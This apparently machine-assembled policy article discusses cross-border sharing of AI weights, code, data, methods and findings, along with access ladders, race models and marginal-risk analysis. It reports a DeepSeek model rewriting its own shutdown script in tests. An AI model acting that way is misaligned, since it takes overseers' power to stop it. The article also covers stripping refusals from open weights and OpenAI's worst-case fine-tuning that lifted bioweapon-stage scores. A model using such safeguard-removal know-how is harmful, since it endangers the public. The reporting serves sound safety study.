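# Sharing and withholding AI knowledge across borders: open model weights, data access and research openness

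## What AI knowledge consists of and how it is shared or withheld

Sharing AI knowledge across borders means letting people in other countries use, study or rebuild AI systems, while withholding it means keeping those abilities inside one company or country. Companies make most of these decisions because they build most of the systems. Governments settle some by law, and international bodies try to coordinate the rest. Arguments for sharing concern science, competition and the interests of countries that cannot build such systems themselves. Those for withholding concern rivalry and misuse, since a model that writes good software for a hospital will also write it for a criminal gang. Policymakers therefore ask whether shared access can take priority without weakening security.

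Critics of withholding sometimes call it "hoarding". The word prejudges whether withholding is justified, because in ordinary speech a hoarder has no good reason to keep things. Used neutrally, it means only that someone has knowledge others could use and does not share it, whether out of greed, caution or legal duty.

Most of the argument concerns large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks. Training one produces a file of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it responds. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion of these numbers and uses 49 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to its model card (DeepSeek, 2026).

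Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that the common labels "open" and "closed" lead to bad policy, because a developer can open or close each component of a model separately, including its data, code and documentation. The five kinds of knowledge that matter most across borders are weights, code, training data, methods, and the findings of tests and incidents.

### The five kinds of knowledge

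Anyone who gets a copy of the developer's weights and has enough computing power can use the model for any purpose, including cyberattacks, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* They can also change it. The American chipmaker AMD stored part of the weights of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in a more compact number format and republished the result, noting the changes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro MXFP4* (2026). Nvidia, also an American chipmaker, runs a later version as a trial service, on terms set out in its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. Nobody can recover a full list of the training data from the weights or use them to repeat the training. The developer cannot undo the sharing, because copies on other people's disks still work if it withdraws its approval.

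AI code consists mainly of the programs that train a model and the programs that run it for users. Developers hold both, though they build on much public software. In October 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its own models. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, call this the first time a leading lab has shared such a tool, and they expect hosting companies to adopt it quickly and run DeepSeek's models more cheaply. Code without weights or chips does not give anyone a working model, but it can make one much cheaper to train or run. A developer can stop publishing updates but cannot take back the version people already have.

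Training data often has many owners. DeepSeek's card for V4 lists public material from the internet, datasets licensed from outside companies, and question-and-answer pairs from its own researchers, a small portion of them possibly based on user input. A developer may have no right to share the licensed data. Anyone who receives a dataset can check it for bias or personal information and train a new model on it. One group of Nvidia's published datasets supplied 12.7 per cent of the training mix for the model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), and other Nvidia datasets supplied a further share. If Nvidia deleted those datasets, the model would keep what it had learned from them. Withdrawal has more effect with controlled-access data, which approved users may work with under set conditions but may not freely copy. The holder can end access, but users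 keep what they have already learned from the data.

Methods are the know-how for building a model, including its design, the order of the training stages, and which settings worked and which failed. They are recorded in papers and internal documents, and researchers carry them in their heads when they change jobs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's technical paper on its largest open model, shows the kind of detail a published recipe can contain. Nvidia trained the model on 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety and then on 5 trillion chosen for quality. The paper also reports that training became unstable at one point and that switching to more precise numbers did not fix it. A rival team with enough chips can skip that experiment. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that nearly every big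 advance in the design of modern AI came from published research that other groups could examine in detail. Methods are the hardest kind of knowledge to take back once shared, because people can remember them without keeping a file.

Findings are what people learn by testing a model or by watching it go wrong. Developers hold many of them, but outside evaluators and governments also produce their own. In late November 2026 the evaluator Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A developer can use such a result to fix the model, and a regulator can use it to decide whether the fix is sufficient. An attacker might also use a finding that describes how to get past a safeguard, so people sometimes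 share findings in confidence first. Published findings are about as hard to take back as published weights. DeepSeek posted a summary of its risk policy on its website on 3 December 2026 and the document was gone by the next day, but users had saved copies, which the Chinese news site 观察者网 used to write *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

Knowledge can also pass between models without anyone sharing weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Nvidia, an American company, had a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba write 5.4 million summaries of court cases for the legal part of the training data for its open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. Brand and Lambert add that Nvidia's Nemotron models have long relied heavily on models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Distillation also works on a model whose weights are private if a customer can collect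 enough of its answers, so a company that withholds its weights may still reveal some of what they contain.

### The steps from internal model to open source

In 2023 the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman proposed six levels of access, which Nobel and colleagues list as fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API (which lets other programs send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. A slightly different scale fits the models of 2026, running from internal use through hosted access, gated download and open weights to full open source.

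An internal model serves the developer's own staff. Outsiders know about it only what the company announces or employees let slip.

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls or has under contract, and customers send requests and get answers. If the weights stay on those servers, the model is closed. Anthropic, an American company, offers its strongest public model this way under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards, meaning training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, and anyone may use it. Anthropic provides Mythos to organisations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical work. Policy researchers use the term structured access for arrangements like this, in which outsiders use or study a model under conditions,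 without getting the weights.

With a gated download, the developer gives the model file only to people who identify themselves, accept a licence or win approval. Meta long distributed its Llama models this way, through a request form. The gate controls who gets the first copy and very little after that, so a gated model is much closer to an open one than to a hosted one, and in practice differs from an open one mostly in convenience. The European Open Source AI Index's *How open is DeepSeek?* rates DeepSeek a little more open than Llama, mainly because its weights and API are easier to access.

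DeepSeek V4 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights, whether or not the developer publishes the data and code. DeepSeek also offers the model through an API. It releases the weights and accompanying code under the MIT licence, a short software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell copies as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek describes the training data only in the broad categories above, which is too little for anyone to rebuild V4 from.

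An open-source AI model comes with weights, code and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra meets most of this definition. In June 2026 the company published several versions of the weights, along with the training recipe, datasets and the practice tasks it used in the later stages of training. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the white paper for the whole model family, Nvidia promises "most of the training data", which in practice means the data it has the right to redistribute. The parts also carry different licences. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a version of the model trained for olympiad mathematics, with the weights under one licence and the training data and 200 new test problems under another.

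People still disagree about how much data a developer must publish for a model to count as open source. Landay, the Stanford director, wants the data itself or a thoroughly documented account that outsiders can audit, and says of open weights alone: "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not require the full dataset but does require a recipe for the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included such a recipe. Other models do meet the standard. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

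The ladder sorts models by what happens to their weights, and it can mislead about how openly developers share other kinds of knowledge. DeepSeek ranks below Nvidia because of the data, yet it gave away serving software that its competitors keep private. A closed company can also publish detailed test results. A government that wants knowledge shared or withheld has to specify which kind it means.

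### Why a release is final and hosted access is not

A weight file is an ordinary computer file, and each download makes a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. The developer therefore cannot turn it off and usually does not know who has it. Taking down the original only stops new downloads from that address. The standard example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people discovered after its release could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that it still circulates. The law does not help much either, because the MIT licence has no termination clause and a court order binds only people within the court's jurisdiction.

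Some of a model's safeguards also stay behind when its weights are released. A model's tendency to refuse requests is trained into the weights, and anyone who has the file can try to train it away. Other safeguards are filters on the developer's servers, like the ones in Concordia AI's test, and a downloaded copy comes without them. DeepSeek acknowledges in its December policy that its control over later use weakens once the weights are out and that the service-side protections do not come with them, as 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The company therefore plans to approve hosted and open releases separately. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* cites the International AI Safety Report 2026's finding that misuse of open-weight models in particular is harder to prevent and trace.

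Every request to a hosted model passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can refuse it, log it or send it elsewhere. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and would sometimes affect harmless requests. From the same day, under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company kept prompts and answers for 30 days for safety review, even for business customers whose earlier terms had provided for no storage. In November it relaxed this policy to let business customers keep these records on their own servers, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Monitoring therefore reduces customers' privacy,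 but large customers can negotiate how much.

A hosted model can also become unavailable suddenly. An export control is a law that requires permission before a good, file or technique goes to foreigners. In mid-2026, an export control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fully offline, according to Stanford HAI. Access to Fable 5 later returned, and by 20 July some paid subscriptions included the model, according to Sood (2026) in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*. The order worked because Anthropic had kept control of the weights. If the weights had already been copied to thousands of disks, the order could have banned further sharing but could not have retrieved those copies.

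To customers, the same power looks like a threat. Landay sees the episode as a preview of how access to closed models could become a bargaining chip in trade disputes, to the detriment of the people who rely on them. A hospital or ministry abroad that runs downloaded weights on its own machines avoids that risk. Even after a provider withdraws access, customers keep the answers they received, the software they built with them and any model they distilled.

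### The position in December 2026

The strongest public models are closed and American, led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight models are Chinese. They are about three months behind on the general index that Raschka (2026) used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On hacking and other cyber skills, Barry estimates a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. American companies have recently narrowed the Chinese lead among open models, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, credits to two October releases from Meta and the startup Reflection. Without those releases, more than twenty Chinese open models would have outranked the best Western one. All these comparisons cover only public models. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, so the gap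 between what they have and what anyone can download may be larger than the public indexes show.

### What counts as an international framework

Companies and individual governments made nearly all the decisions described so far. An international framework is an arrangement between states, or a law whose effects cross a border. Export controls are in the second group, as is the European Union's AI Act, which also binds foreign companies that sell into the EU. China may add another such law. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed that developers get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert note that open-source technology would receive approval automatically.

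Arrangements between states vary in how binding they are. A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. A declaration records what governments say they intend, and the best known is from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Technical networks let government bodies that test models, such as the national AI safety institutes, compare methods and results. A company's release policy is not an international framework, even if its products are used in many countries.

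Findings pass between states more readily than the other four kinds of knowledge. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a regular scientific report on the capabilities and risks of AI, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the latest edition. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts among them had the final say over the text. The report does not require any government or company to share weights, code or data.

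## Arguments and formal models: when sharing raises or lowers risk

Academics had hardly discussed whether openness in AI is good for the world before 2017, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined its effects one by one in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. His answer depends on the time horizon and the kind of knowledge shared. He mostly used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and research ideas as soon as a lab has them. He did not discuss model weights separately, so applying his argument to them is an extrapolation.

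### Openness now and openness later

In the short term, Bostrom favours almost every kind of openness. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop others from using it, so sharing it benefits more people at almost no extra cost. Over several years, openness may also reduce investment, because a company that cannot keep an idea to itself earns less from it and may spend less on finding the next one. Companies would still have some reasons to invest: they need their own researchers to make sense of other people's discoveries, they have a head start while rivals copy, and talented researchers like to work where they can publish. Bostrom concludes that one company choosing to be more open probably speeds up progress, but he cannot tell whether a law or norm that pushed every company into openness would speed it up or slow it down.

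In the long-term half of the argument, which is about AI at or above human level, he distinguishes the control problem, how to build a system that does what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. Openness makes the control problem harder because it brings competitors closer together. If a developer needs six more months to build and test the controls after everything else works, it can take that time with a comfortable lead, but in a tight race the delay would let a less careful competitor finish first. Similarly, only a developer with a lead to spare can accept a safety measure that slows the system down.

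On the other hand, openness lets outsiders work on safety, and Bostrom suspects that safety gains more from outsiders than performance does. A team soon finds out if its system is less capable than it thought, but it can fool itself about safety for much longer. Openness also makes it less likely that one small group ends up with all the benefits. He still leans towards thinking a closer race makes the political problem harder to solve overall, because many powerful actors would find it harder to agree on anything, including restraint.

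His verdicts differ by kind of knowledge. Publishing science and code is good now but might be harmful in the last stage before very advanced AI, so a lab might start open and close later. But he points out that a policy the lab can reverse is no use as a promise to share the benefits. He treats data much like code, but notes that sharing it also raises privacy problems for users and that many datasets are useful for only one application. Openness about safety methods seems to him "unambiguously good", as long as it does not give away too much else. Openness about capabilities, meaning what the systems can do and how fast they are improving, helps governments prepare but might also intensify the race.

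His argument about code applies even more strongly to weights, because a rival who gets the weights doesn't have to pay for the training run that an algorithm alone would still require. But a release lifts followers only to the level of the released model, so the leading closed developers keep their lead of about three months. Whether that lead is enough depends on how long the safety work takes, which is an empirical question.

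### Attackers and defenders

The standard framework for misuse by outsiders, which is a separate worry from a race between developers, comes from Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They wrote it after OpenAI had held back a text generator for fear of misuse, and they noticed that both sides of the resulting dispute were borrowing arguments from computer security. They asked whether those arguments hold for AI.

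A publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have had it anyway. It therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific insight mainly helps experts who were already close to finding it. Code helps less capable people, and trained weights help those who cannot afford the computing power for training.

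Defenders also gain only what they did not already know. But for that knowledge to protect everyone at risk, a fix has to be possible, someone has to work on it, and it has to reach everyone who needs it.

All these factors favor publishing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, since finding flaws is easier than making scientific discoveries. So publishing a flaw after warning the software's maker usually helps defenders more than attackers.

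In biology, however, a paper on how to make a dangerous virus may give defenders little they can use, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. There is still no vaccine for HIV. The design of a uranium centrifuge is even less useful for defense, since it does not help anyone build a better bunker. Flaws in some ordinary locks are also hard to fix once published. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any single key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building.

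AI falls somewhere between these cases, depending on the attack. In one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, a gang faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The gang exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. They tentatively conclude that publication harms security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so net harm to security is not by itself a reason to withhold research.

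Their examples are from 2020, and AI systems have since become good at finding flaws in software, the area where defenders have the best prospects. This makes a single verdict on "AI" even less useful, because the same model file could favour defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology.

### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for measuring the marginal risk of releasing a model, meaning the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This comparison is needed because evidence that a model can help with a crime does not show that releasing it makes the crime more common.

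1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here, criminal gangs break into hospital networks to extort money.
2. Estimate the existing risk without the open model. The gangs make 400 serious attempts a year.
3. Describe the existing defences. Hospitals stop 90 per cent of attempts, which leaves 40 break-ins.
4. Estimate what the release adds. With the new model the gangs would make 600 attempts a year. With hosted models and older open ones they would have reached 480 anyway. If hospitals still stop 90 per cent, that is 60 break-ins against 48, so the marginal risk is 12.
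5. Ask how easily defenders can respond, including with the model itself. Hospital technicians use it to find and fix their own flaws, and the share of attempts they stop goes up.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. In this example every number is one.

The fifth step can reverse the result:

| Case | Attempts | Share stopped | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 480 | 90% | 48 |
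| Release, no new defences | 600 | 90% | 60 |
| Release, hospitals fix flaws slowly | 600 | 91% | 54 |
| Release, hospitals fix flaws quickly | 600 | 93% | 42 |
| No release, same help from a hosted model | 480 | 93% | 34 |

The release causes six extra break-ins a year if repairs are slow and prevents six if they are quick. The break-even point is 92 per cent. Whether this model is dangerous therefore depends on a difference of one or two percentage points in how well hospitals defend themselves, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

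In the last row, hospitals could have had the same help from a hosted model, so the release accounts for none of their improvement and adds about eight break-ins. An estimate that subtracts what attackers could have done without the release must do the same for defenders.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six, they concluded, was enough on its own to show that open models add risk, though they did not say the studies were wrong. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such pictures easy for non-experts to produce, the models could run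 on a phone, and no good defence was in sight.

The February 2024 verdict on software flaws should not be applied to 2026 models, which are far better at hacking. It was also based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. That may still hold because closed models still lead on cyber skills, but only for defenders who can get them and use them in time.

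Kapoor and colleagues list several of the framework's limits. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

Comparing each release with what is already available creates another difficulty when many developers do it. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each model adds 12 break-ins to what the previous one made possible. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little, but together they have added 120 break-ins. Shevlane and Dafoe had already addressed this problem for research papers. They advise researchers to disregard the fact that someone else would soon publish the same thing, and to ask which decision the whole field should adopt. A regulator would do better to compare each release with what was available on a fixed date than with what was available just before the release.

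### Races between developers

The idea that a close race leads competitors to cut back on safety is older than Bostrom's 2017 article. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned it into a small mathematical model.

Each team has a capability x, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is x − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, while at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability tends to decide the race, and a team gains little by skipping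 precautions.

Take two teams. The safety level they settle on depends on what they know.

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each considers cutting its safety s by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing, so the team gains εes/μ. It also loses ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway and now runs the extra risk in those cases. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(2e). If that exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

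If each team knows only its own capability, x, the equilibrium safety level is s = x/(1 + e), again capped at 1. Weak teams therefore take more risks than strong ones. But a weak team wins only if the other is even weaker, so a reckless winner is rare when μ is large.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its capability advantage, Δ. The trailing team can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the trailing team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The trailing team therefore stays back as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, so a narrower lead results in less safety.

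Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might draw gives the chance that the race ends in disaster:

| Maximum capability and enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues sum up their result by saying that more information increases the danger. The first column supports them, but no government can stop a lab from knowing its own capabilities. The realistic choice is therefore between the other two columns, and which of them is safer varies. In the second row, openness about capabilities makes the race safer, an exception they mention for low enmity and low μ. More competitors increase the risk. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, it rises from 50 to 80 per cent when nobody knows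 anything and from 67 to 83 per cent when everyone knows everything.

Information in this model covers only how capable each rival is, so sharing it corresponds to publishing test results. Publishing weights or code instead shrinks the lead Δ. Since the leader's safety level is Δ/e, a release that halves the lead also halves the safety level unless it halves the enmity e too. It could do so, since Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology as a way to build trust between rivals. The model cannot be used to estimate how much trust a given release would build.

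The older model's least realistic feature is that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, the chance of winning depends on the difference in score and on a number m, called decisiveness. A team that is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. If the lead is 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the older one.

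Whether openness raises or lowers risk depends on how much luck matters. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge when m was above about 6, and safer below it. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a state little, and a state that knows it is far behind has no reason to gamble. But two states that discover they are level will both drop their precautions if small leads decide the outcome.

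Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with two Cold War examples. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles that his country did not have. American officials believed they were far behind and rushed to build their own. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Honest figures might have prevented that race. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 made the Americans hurry by showing them that their rival was slightly ahead. These examples show that the mechanism is possible, but they do not test the model, because nobody measured m for either race and Emery-Xu and colleagues picked cases that fit.

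The practical advice is to share information about capabilities early, while research is uncertain, and to keep it private near the end. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, which would favour sharing. For anyone who thinks it is close, the same equations would favour keeping the information private.

### Sharing safety knowledge

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a way that sharing safety methods, which Bostrom saw as the easy case, can go wrong. In their preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, they model two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. At any point each can wait, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Each use may win the competition, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both.

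In one of their examples, where enmity between the states is fairly low, the weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the powerful version carries a risk above about 20 per cent, two evenly matched states can both settle for the weaker one. But if researchers share a discovery that cuts the powerful version's risk to 16 per cent, both states switch to it, and the risk they run each time rises from 5 per cent to 16. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers speed up because they have better brakes.

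This effect ends once states use their most powerful version, after which any further safety improvement only lowers risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they take such risks anyway, so small safety discoveries are safer to share with an enemy than with a mild competitor. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a partial fix until it is good enough to make a large difference.

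This argument supports secrecy less than it may seem to. It applies only if states have been holding back because of the risk and the discovery makes the powerful version safe enough to tempt them but still dangerous. Most AI safety findings are also about products already on sale, where no one is holding back. Still, "share safety research" is a good rule with exceptions, so Bostrom's "unambiguously" was too strong.

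Sharing can also be part of a bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which the leading state shares some technical discoveries and the lagging state gives up pursuing one dangerous technology. Both sides keep the pact without an outside enforcer because it is in their interest. When the rewards for being first are high, whether the pact holds depends on how far ahead the leading state is.

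All these models describe hypothetical teams, and their results follow if teams choose safety the way the equations assume. Observations of real labs can't disprove the math, but they could easily show that the models don't apply. Real developers sell products every month instead of racing for one prize, they can lose customers over an accident, and governments can regulate them. The most important assumptions are that safety slows development, that rivals would rather risk disaster than lose, and that small leads are decisive. All three are empirical, and none of the papers measures them for AI.

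### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The same disagreements came up publicly in July 2026, after press reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, companies and other organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It first had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Anthropic is on neither list, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July.

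The two sides mostly agree on competition. The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task, and that the resulting competition lowers costs. Amodei accepts that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

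The signatories and Amodei also agree in general that organisations gain control by running their own copy of a model. They keep their data, can adapt the model and cannot be locked into one supplier. The signatories could have cited Anthropic's own customers, who had recently lost access to Fable 5 for a time.

The signatories and Amodei disagree about how open models affect defenders. The signatories write that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that many independent teams will find and fix more weaknesses than a few companies can. They add that closed models can fail too, through break-ins or in ways outsiders cannot see. Amodei answers that the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, he writes, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years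 even in the best case.

Both may be right, because they are talking about different attacks. The signatories draw on software, where a fix can spread in days, and Amodei draws on biology, where, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted, some viruses are very hard to defend against. The letter's comparison with open-source software is also imperfect. Programmers who find a flaw in a widely used program can send everyone a corrected version, but if researchers find a dangerous ability in a released model and publish a safer one, attackers will keep the old copy. The point that closed models also fail is fair, and Kapoor and colleagues made it earlier when they noted that hosted access is not risk-free. It shows that the gap in risk between open and closed models may be smaller than people think, but not that open models are safer.

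The last dispute is about mandatory testing. Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and control risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He adds that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. The signatories support evaluation in general terms but do not ask for a legal requirement. They want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

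Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for a hosted model, which the developer can change after the first bad incident, but much less sense for open weights, because by then other people already have copies. Amodei has the better argument on this point, at least for the most capable models. But he expects too much of testing when he says it should settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. A test before release can measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it, and researchers have run such experiments. Such a test cannot measure how quickly hospitals install patches or how long a vaccine takes, so somebody has to collect that information separately.

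Amodei also says that open weights are only his second concern. His first is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He writes that whether the weights are open is irrelevant to this concern, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would therefore solve neither problem.

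### Commercial motives and concentration of power

Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. The charge is plausible on its face, because a company that sells access to closed models gains if customers cannot get free ones. Amodei replies that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open weights, that such a ban would shield American companies from competition, and that this has never been his goal. The first claim is a matter of record, but nobody can check the last, which is about his motive. Measures he does support could also help Anthropic. He wants to stop rivals from training on its models' answers on an industrial scale, and he supports compulsory tests, which a rich company can pay for more easily.

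Companies that favour openness have commercial interests too. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes "strategic market openness", in which a company opens a valuable component because doing so serves its wider business. Google's openness, for instance, brought customers to its specialised AI servers. Nvidia sells the hardware on which people run open models, so free models give people a reason to buy more chips. Google and OpenAI signed the letter while selling closed models of their own, which also suggests that the two camps are less separate than the charge implies. Commercial motives on both sides are a reason to check companies' claims carefully, but they do not make those claims false.

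A stronger argument for openness, whatever anyone's motives, is that if a few companies control the most capable systems, they decide what everybody else may do with them. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) warns that current AI development risks consolidating power in a handful of dominant technology companies. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model alone defines acceptable behaviour for all its users, while people who hold the weights can set different rules. For a country without a leading lab, the rules for closed models come from foreign companies, which answer to a foreign government. Kapoor and colleagues also worry about monoculture, in which thousands of products depend on the same model and fail together.

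Open weights let more companies compete in building products, but Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they do much about the markets for chips and computing power, which are already highly concentrated. Open weights spread the use of AI, while the ability to build new models remains with those who have the chips. Even Llama 2, a modest model by current standards, would have cost about $6 million to train at early 2024 prices. Bostrom argued in 2017 that if everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computers, which tends to be those who are already rich and powerful.

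The argument from concentration also conflicts with the race models, because it counts having more actors with near-leading systems as a benefit, while in the race models this is a danger. Researchers could measure how many such actors a release creates and how carefully they behave, but not how much risk of accident or misuse is worth accepting to keep a few companies or governments from dominating everyone else. That is a value judgement, and people in countries without a leading lab may reasonably make it differently from people in San Francisco.

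## Experiments on what released weights can do and whether safeguards hold

Researchers can test part of the dispute about misuse directly by measuring what people can do with a released model and whether any safeguards hold after release. Anyone with moderate technical skill can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already altered thousands of open text models for this purpose. Evaluators therefore learn little about what an attacker could do with a model if they test only the version its developer published.

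### What an altered model can do

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters, in August 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled team of attackers with good training software and at least $1 million of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers made one version of gpt-oss as good at biology as they could and another as good at hacking as they could. Both versions almost never refused a request, and OpenAI released neither.

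They compared these versions with o3, then a leading closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of the level it calls "High", at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it probably fell short too. They included the Chinese models, which attackers could already download, to estimate how much risk releasing gpt-oss would add.

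One biology test asked for long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Testing only the published version would not have revealed this ability.

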